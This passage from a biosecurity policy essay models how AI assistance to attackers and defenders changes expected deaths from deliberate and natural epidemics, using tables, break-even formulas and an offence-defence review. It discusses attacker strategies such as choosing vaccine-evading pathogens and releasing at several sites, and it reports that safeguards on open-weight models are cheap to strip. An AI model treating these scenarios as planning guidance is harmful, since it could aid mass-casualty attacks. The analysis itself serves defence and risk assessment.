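Attackers choose pathogens deliberately. If AI helps them find one that existing vaccines and treatments work poorly against, s rises and f_a falls. This is most likely in scenarios where u is also high, because a model that helps many people attack probably also helps them choose a pathogen. An analyst who averages each input separately will miss this correlation.

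Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is weak and mostly adds inexperienced attackers. In the other, AI is strong and attackers use it to evade vaccines.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the number of attacks | 2-fold | 12-fold | 7-fold |
| Deaths per attack before defensive uplift | 1 million | 4 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of those deaths prevented | 57% | 0% | 28.5% |
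| Deaths from attacks per year | 1,300 | 72,000 | 36,600 |

Putting the first three averages into the formula gives 18,800 deaths a year from attacks, about half the true average of 36,600. With f_n still at 57%, AI then appears to prevent a net 9,200 deaths a year. Calculating each future separately and then averaging the results shows that it causes a net 8,700. The inputs have the same averages in both calculations, so the correlation alone reverses the sign.

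There is little evidence on how strong this correlation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a debate about whether dangerous AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or bring in novices. More novices would raise u but might lower s, since newcomers are likely to be less able than the people who could already attack. Making existing experts more capable would raise s with little change in u. In Righetti's scenario where attackers get help finding a pathogen, deaths per epidemic rise fourfold, well above the 2.5 in the table. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

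### Several outbreaks at once

An attacker could release a pathogen in several cities on the same day, which would raise the chance that at least one outbreak takes off. More attacks would then become epidemics, so u would rise. This changes the net estimate little, because Righetti already gives a release of a suitable pathogen an 80% chance of taking off. If only AI-assisted attackers used several sites, and at least one outbreak then always took off, u would rise from 7 to 8.75, still far below 17.

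The lost time matters more. Suppose hospitals notice the outbreak in one city at the usual size, but nine other cities have outbreaks just as large. The response then starts with ten times as many infections as it would with a single outbreak, which puts it 3.3 doubling times behind. For the invented virus with a generation time of 6 days, that is 9 days at R = 2.5, 28 days at R = 1.5 and 69 days at R = 1.2. At R = 1.5, an AI tool that saved a month would barely make up for the delay. For comparison, *The Defender's Advantage*, an essay by the blogger aghuff, reports that a US programme that tests arriving air travellers detected a new influenza variant seven days before anyone else published a sequence.

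Several outbreaks are also easier to notice than one. If each city had a 20% chance of spotting its outbreak in a given week, the chance that at least one of ten cities would spot theirs would be 89%. A cluster of the same rare disease in distant cities would also suggest an attack, and officials might act sooner. But the published estimates of what faster vaccines achieve come from epidemics with a single origin, so an analyst should use a lower f_a for attacks at many sites.

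### When the countermeasure fails

A faster vaccine saves lives only if it works. Allowing for failure lowers both f_a and f_n by more than the chance of failure suggests, because most deaths occur in epidemics without a working vaccine.

In an earlier invented example, an epidemic kills 4 million people with no vaccine and 2.5 million with one developed at today's speed. If a faster vaccine cuts the 2.5 million by 57%, 1.08 million die. Now suppose that any vaccine has a 73% chance of working, the figure Glennerster and colleagues cite for the leading COVID-19 candidates. Average deaths are then 2.9 million at today's speed and 1.86 million with the faster vaccine. That is a 36% reduction, just above the break-even point of 33%. If the chance of success dropped below 68%, AI would do net harm.

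A vaccine's protection can also fade. According to figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that aghuff cites, COVID-19 vaccines gave children and adolescents 52% protection against hospitalisation in the first four months after a dose, but 19% by the end of a year. In the same essay, aghuff argues that designing vaccines quickly is most useful against a pathogen that changes slowly, and much less useful against a respiratory virus that mutates too fast for a vaccination campaign to keep up.

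Better AI may not solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for agents developed with a weaker one. Defences that don't depend on a vaccine are therefore worth modelling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reducing the spread of pathogens indoors and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Cleaner indoor air would lower R in the outbreak model from the first day, and it would still help if every vaccine candidate failed.

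### Attackers can start sooner

Anyone with access can use a new model on the day of its release, but defenders need factories, trials and trained staff before they can turn it into doses. In the formula, u rises immediately while f_a and f_n start near zero.

Suppose u jumps to 7 today and the share of deaths prevented rises linearly to 57% over 15 years, the time assumed in the preprint on vaccine investments for building a 100-day system. In the first year, AI adds about 22,000 expected deaths. From year 9, it reduces expected deaths each year, but the reductions don't offset the earlier increase until year 18. If the defences all arrived together at the end of year 15, AI would by then have added about 340,000 expected deaths, and offsetting them would take another 20 years. A single estimate for "the world with AI" could show a benefit of 16,700 lives a year and leave out the deaths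 added while the defences were being built.

Attackers may not gain that quickly. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told reporters that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). If u stayed for five years near 1.1, the value suggested by the mid-2025 laboratory trial, and then jumped to 7 while the defences grew as before, AI would still do net harm from year 5 to year 9. But the lives saved in the first five years would outweigh that harm, and the running total would never show net harm after the first few months.

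That makes a head start valuable, but only if defenders use it. RAND (2026) announced a strategy of nine safeguards that Guerra's team designed, and warned that some of them will take years to build, test and put in place. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI one of its technology priorities only after a meeting in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. Much of the funding for resilience also comes in small amounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute for projects that protect societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024.

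### Unequal access to AI and to vaccines

Giving vetted defenders a stronger model than the public gets, as OpenAI plans, lowers u only to the extent that attackers lack a good alternative. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Guerra, describes tests of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Her team found that these models were quite comparable to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If that is right, u depends on the best open-weight model, whatever safeguards the leading companies use.

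Specialised biological tools are even more open. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

Restrictions can still delay the rise in attacks while defences improve. In the base case, preventing the sevenfold rise for a year avoids 22,500 expected deaths if defences have not yet improved, and 9,700 if defences already prevent 57% of deaths. Guerra also stresses that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, so open access to a model raises u by less than open access to everything an attacker needs.

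Access to AI is also unequal among defenders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A surveillance tool that few health ministries can run would lower deaths mainly in countries that already detect outbreaks early.

Late doses have a larger effect on the result. High-income and upper-middle-income countries account for only 39% of the lives saved in Barnsley and colleagues' estimate. If AI's benefit reached only those countries, the share of deaths prevented worldwide would fall from 57% to 22%. AI would then add 7,100 deaths a year, even if the technology and the number of attacks stayed the same. AI breaks even only if at least 57% of its full benefit reaches people. On prevention, RAND similarly finds that several of its nine safeguards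 lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

### How attackers, the public and governments react

The formula treats u as fixed, but attackers can choose between weapons. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. They told her that pathogens are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't time or aim an epidemic, and can't protect allies without revealing the plan. For almost any practical goal, another weapon is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes those other weapons easier to use, so biological ones may not become more attractive in comparison.

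This argument applies directly to Righetti's estimate, which assumes that science graduates and other people become twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, u is about 4.3 instead of 7, and the break-even point drops from 33% to 21%. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, since such a person doesn't need to target particular people. Olvera also accepts that automated laboratories, or economic shocks that leave more people desperate, could change the calculation.

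Strong defences might discourage attacks. RAND counts early warning, tracing the attacker and rapid outbreak response as deterrents in its strategy, and a Belfer Center report led by Elizabeth Sherwood Randall proposes "deterrence by resilience" as a framework for the United States. Deterrence would lower u, but if AI prevented only 14% of deaths, deterrence would have to stop more than half of the attacks to break even. RAND also expects well-funded groups and states to respond more to the risk of getting caught, while cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual. Righetti's model covers only individuals and very small groups, whom deterrence may affect least.

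The public's reaction changes M_a. No deliberate epidemic on this scale has happened, so modellers have to base their assumptions about people's behaviour on natural ones. Fear of an attack could make people stay at home more strictly and for longer. Attacks would then contribute less to the total, and a faster vaccine could save either more or fewer lives per attack, because the value of speed is S-shaped.

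People could also distrust a vaccine that a government rushed out while looking for a culprit. If half refused it, f_a would fall by roughly half. Governments that feared a second release might keep doses for their own soldiers and citizens, which would lower the share of deaths prevented abroad. All of these reactions are plausible, so it is better to run the model with both a strict and a loose version of the public's response to an attack than to choose one.

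### Does biology favour the attacker?

Much of the disagreement about AI in biology is about whether attackers have a built-in advantage. Aveggio and colleagues' RAND report, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), concludes that attackers do, based on five asymmetries. Four favour attackers and one favours defenders. Stephen Turner summarises them in his essay *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. The next table lists each asymmetry with replies, mostly from *The Defender's Advantage*.

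| Asymmetry | RAND's reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pathogens multiply while vaccines go through discovery, trials and manufacture | Moderna gave the first trial dose of its COVID-19 vaccine about 65 days after the genome came out |
| Cost | Preparing an attack costs far less than vaccines, stockpiles and staff | Defenders can reuse the same platform in every later outbreak, while each plot starts from the beginning |
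| Number of threats | Attackers choose one of over 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, and defenders must cover all of them | Surveillance and vaccine platforms work without predicting the pathogen |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers can try again, but one failure of defence could be a catastrophe | Attackers need every step to succeed in secret |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders have more money, laboratories and open science, though this lead could shrink | Governments can protect the lead by funding it |

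*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) agrees with RAND. It argues that cures for engineered pathogens would lag behind new threats, that self-replication multiplies the damage in the meantime, and that many viruses still have no cure. It therefore recommends that governments restrict access to AI systems that can engineer such weapons. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adds that safety constrains defence but not offence. Trials take up much of a vaccine's timetable because it has to be safe for healthy people.

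aghuff argues that defenders can win, and estimates a probability of about 76% that synthetic biology gives them a structural advantage, provided that governments regulate and fund it properly. The essay also shows that governments may not do so. In August 2025, for instance, the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects.

Feldman and Feldman (2025) are much less optimistic in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*. They argue that software can't reliably recognise a dangerous design and that capable attackers can run open models in private. Since prevention will sometimes fail, they call a response that outpaces the spread of a pathogen "the only viable defense". That response may still be too slow. Their evidence is about software filters, so it doesn't rule out other prevention, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA.

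RAND's side is more convincing about speed. The 65 days in the table end with one dose in an early trial, but a race model needs the date when enough people are protected. The essay also states lower confidence, about 30%, that mRNA is the right main tool against fast-mutating respiratory viruses. These viruses are among the most likely causes of a pandemic, so the case for defenders is weakest for threats that account for many of the expected deaths.

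The argument about tolerance for failure is weaker. In a calculation of expected deaths, a failed defence adds the epidemic's death toll multiplied by its probability. It outweighs many successes only if the death toll is enormous, which the analyst can check in the upper tail of M_a. Cost also matters less than it seems, because governments can spend far more than attackers do and the same spending reduces deaths in natural epidemics, a benefit that a contest between attackers and defenders leaves out.

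Even if attackers have the advantage now, a net estimate needs to measure how AI changes that balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats whether and how AI shifts the balance as the useful question for cybersecurity. In a passage about biology quoted in *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that attack and defence are asymmetric but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

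The direction of the shift could also change over time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders benefit at high levels. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, so this is only a hypothesis for biology. The pattern fits the timing example above, in which AI does harm for years before it helps.

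The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't settle the matter. It says that one study suggests offence is currently favoured in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further towards offence. That study is RAND's, so the two reports shouldn't count as separate evidence. The safety report leaves open how to steer the balance towards safety, finds little evidence on how well resilience measures work, and says that policymakers must weigh whether defensive AI would bring a net security benefit. It also says that using AI to improve detection and speed up vaccine and drug development is likely to be a key part of the answer, given the limits of current safeguards.

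### Changing two assumptions together

Testing one assumption at a time can make a result look safer than it is. The next table keeps the sevenfold rise in attacks and changes two other assumptions together. Across the columns, AI-assisted countermeasures work less well in attacks, because attackers chose the pathogen to defeat them. Down the rows, the countermeasures prevent fewer deaths in natural epidemics, for example because doses arrive late in poor countries. Each cell shows the change in expected deaths per year.

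| Share of deaths prevented in natural epidemics | 57% prevented in attacks | 28% prevented in attacks | None prevented in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | −16,700 | −9,200 | −1,700 |
| 43% | −10,600 | −3,200 | +4,300 |
| 28% | −4,600 | +2,900 | +10,400 |

Neither change reverses the sign alone. If the countermeasures fail completely in attacks, total deaths still fall by 1,700 a year, and if they work half as well in natural epidemics, total deaths still fall by 4,600. With both changes, AI adds 10,400 deaths a year. An analyst who tested them separately would report that the benefit survives both. In this example, the sign flips where

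$$26{,}250\,f_a + 42{,}500\,f_n = 22{,}500$$

The left-hand side is the number of deaths that better defences prevent, and the right-hand side is the number that the extra attacks would add without them. A percentage point of f_n prevents 1.6 times as many deaths as a percentage point of f_a, because natural epidemics cause more of the deaths. If countermeasures prevented no deaths in attacks, they would have to prevent 53% of deaths in natural epidemics to break even.

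The sign in the bottom right corner also depends on which natural epidemics the estimate includes, even when the assumptions about AI stay the same. The previous section's alternative assumption, one natural pandemic every 209 years that kills 20 million people, more than doubles the expected deaths from natural epidemics. This changes the result in that corner from 10,400 more deaths a year to 4,800 fewer. If the estimate leaves out natural epidemics, every cell in the table becomes positive.

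### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Do both uplift figures describe the same AI system? If attackers and defenders have access to different ones, the estimate should use the best system that each side can actually get.
2. Do they cover the same period? A defence that will be ready in 15 years can't offset attacks next year.
3. Are natural outbreaks in or out? The estimate should show deaths from attacks separately in either case.
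4. Does it count each defence once? Historical death tolls already include the vaccines and quarantines of their time, and a stockpile and a faster vaccine partly save the same people.
5. Which NPIs does it assume, for how long, and do people behave the same way in an attack? A figure for lives saved per day means little without this.
6. Does it show the tails? Look for the mean as well as the median, the share of expected deaths that comes from the very largest epidemics, and at least one run in which frequent attacks, deadlier pathogens and failed vaccines occur together.
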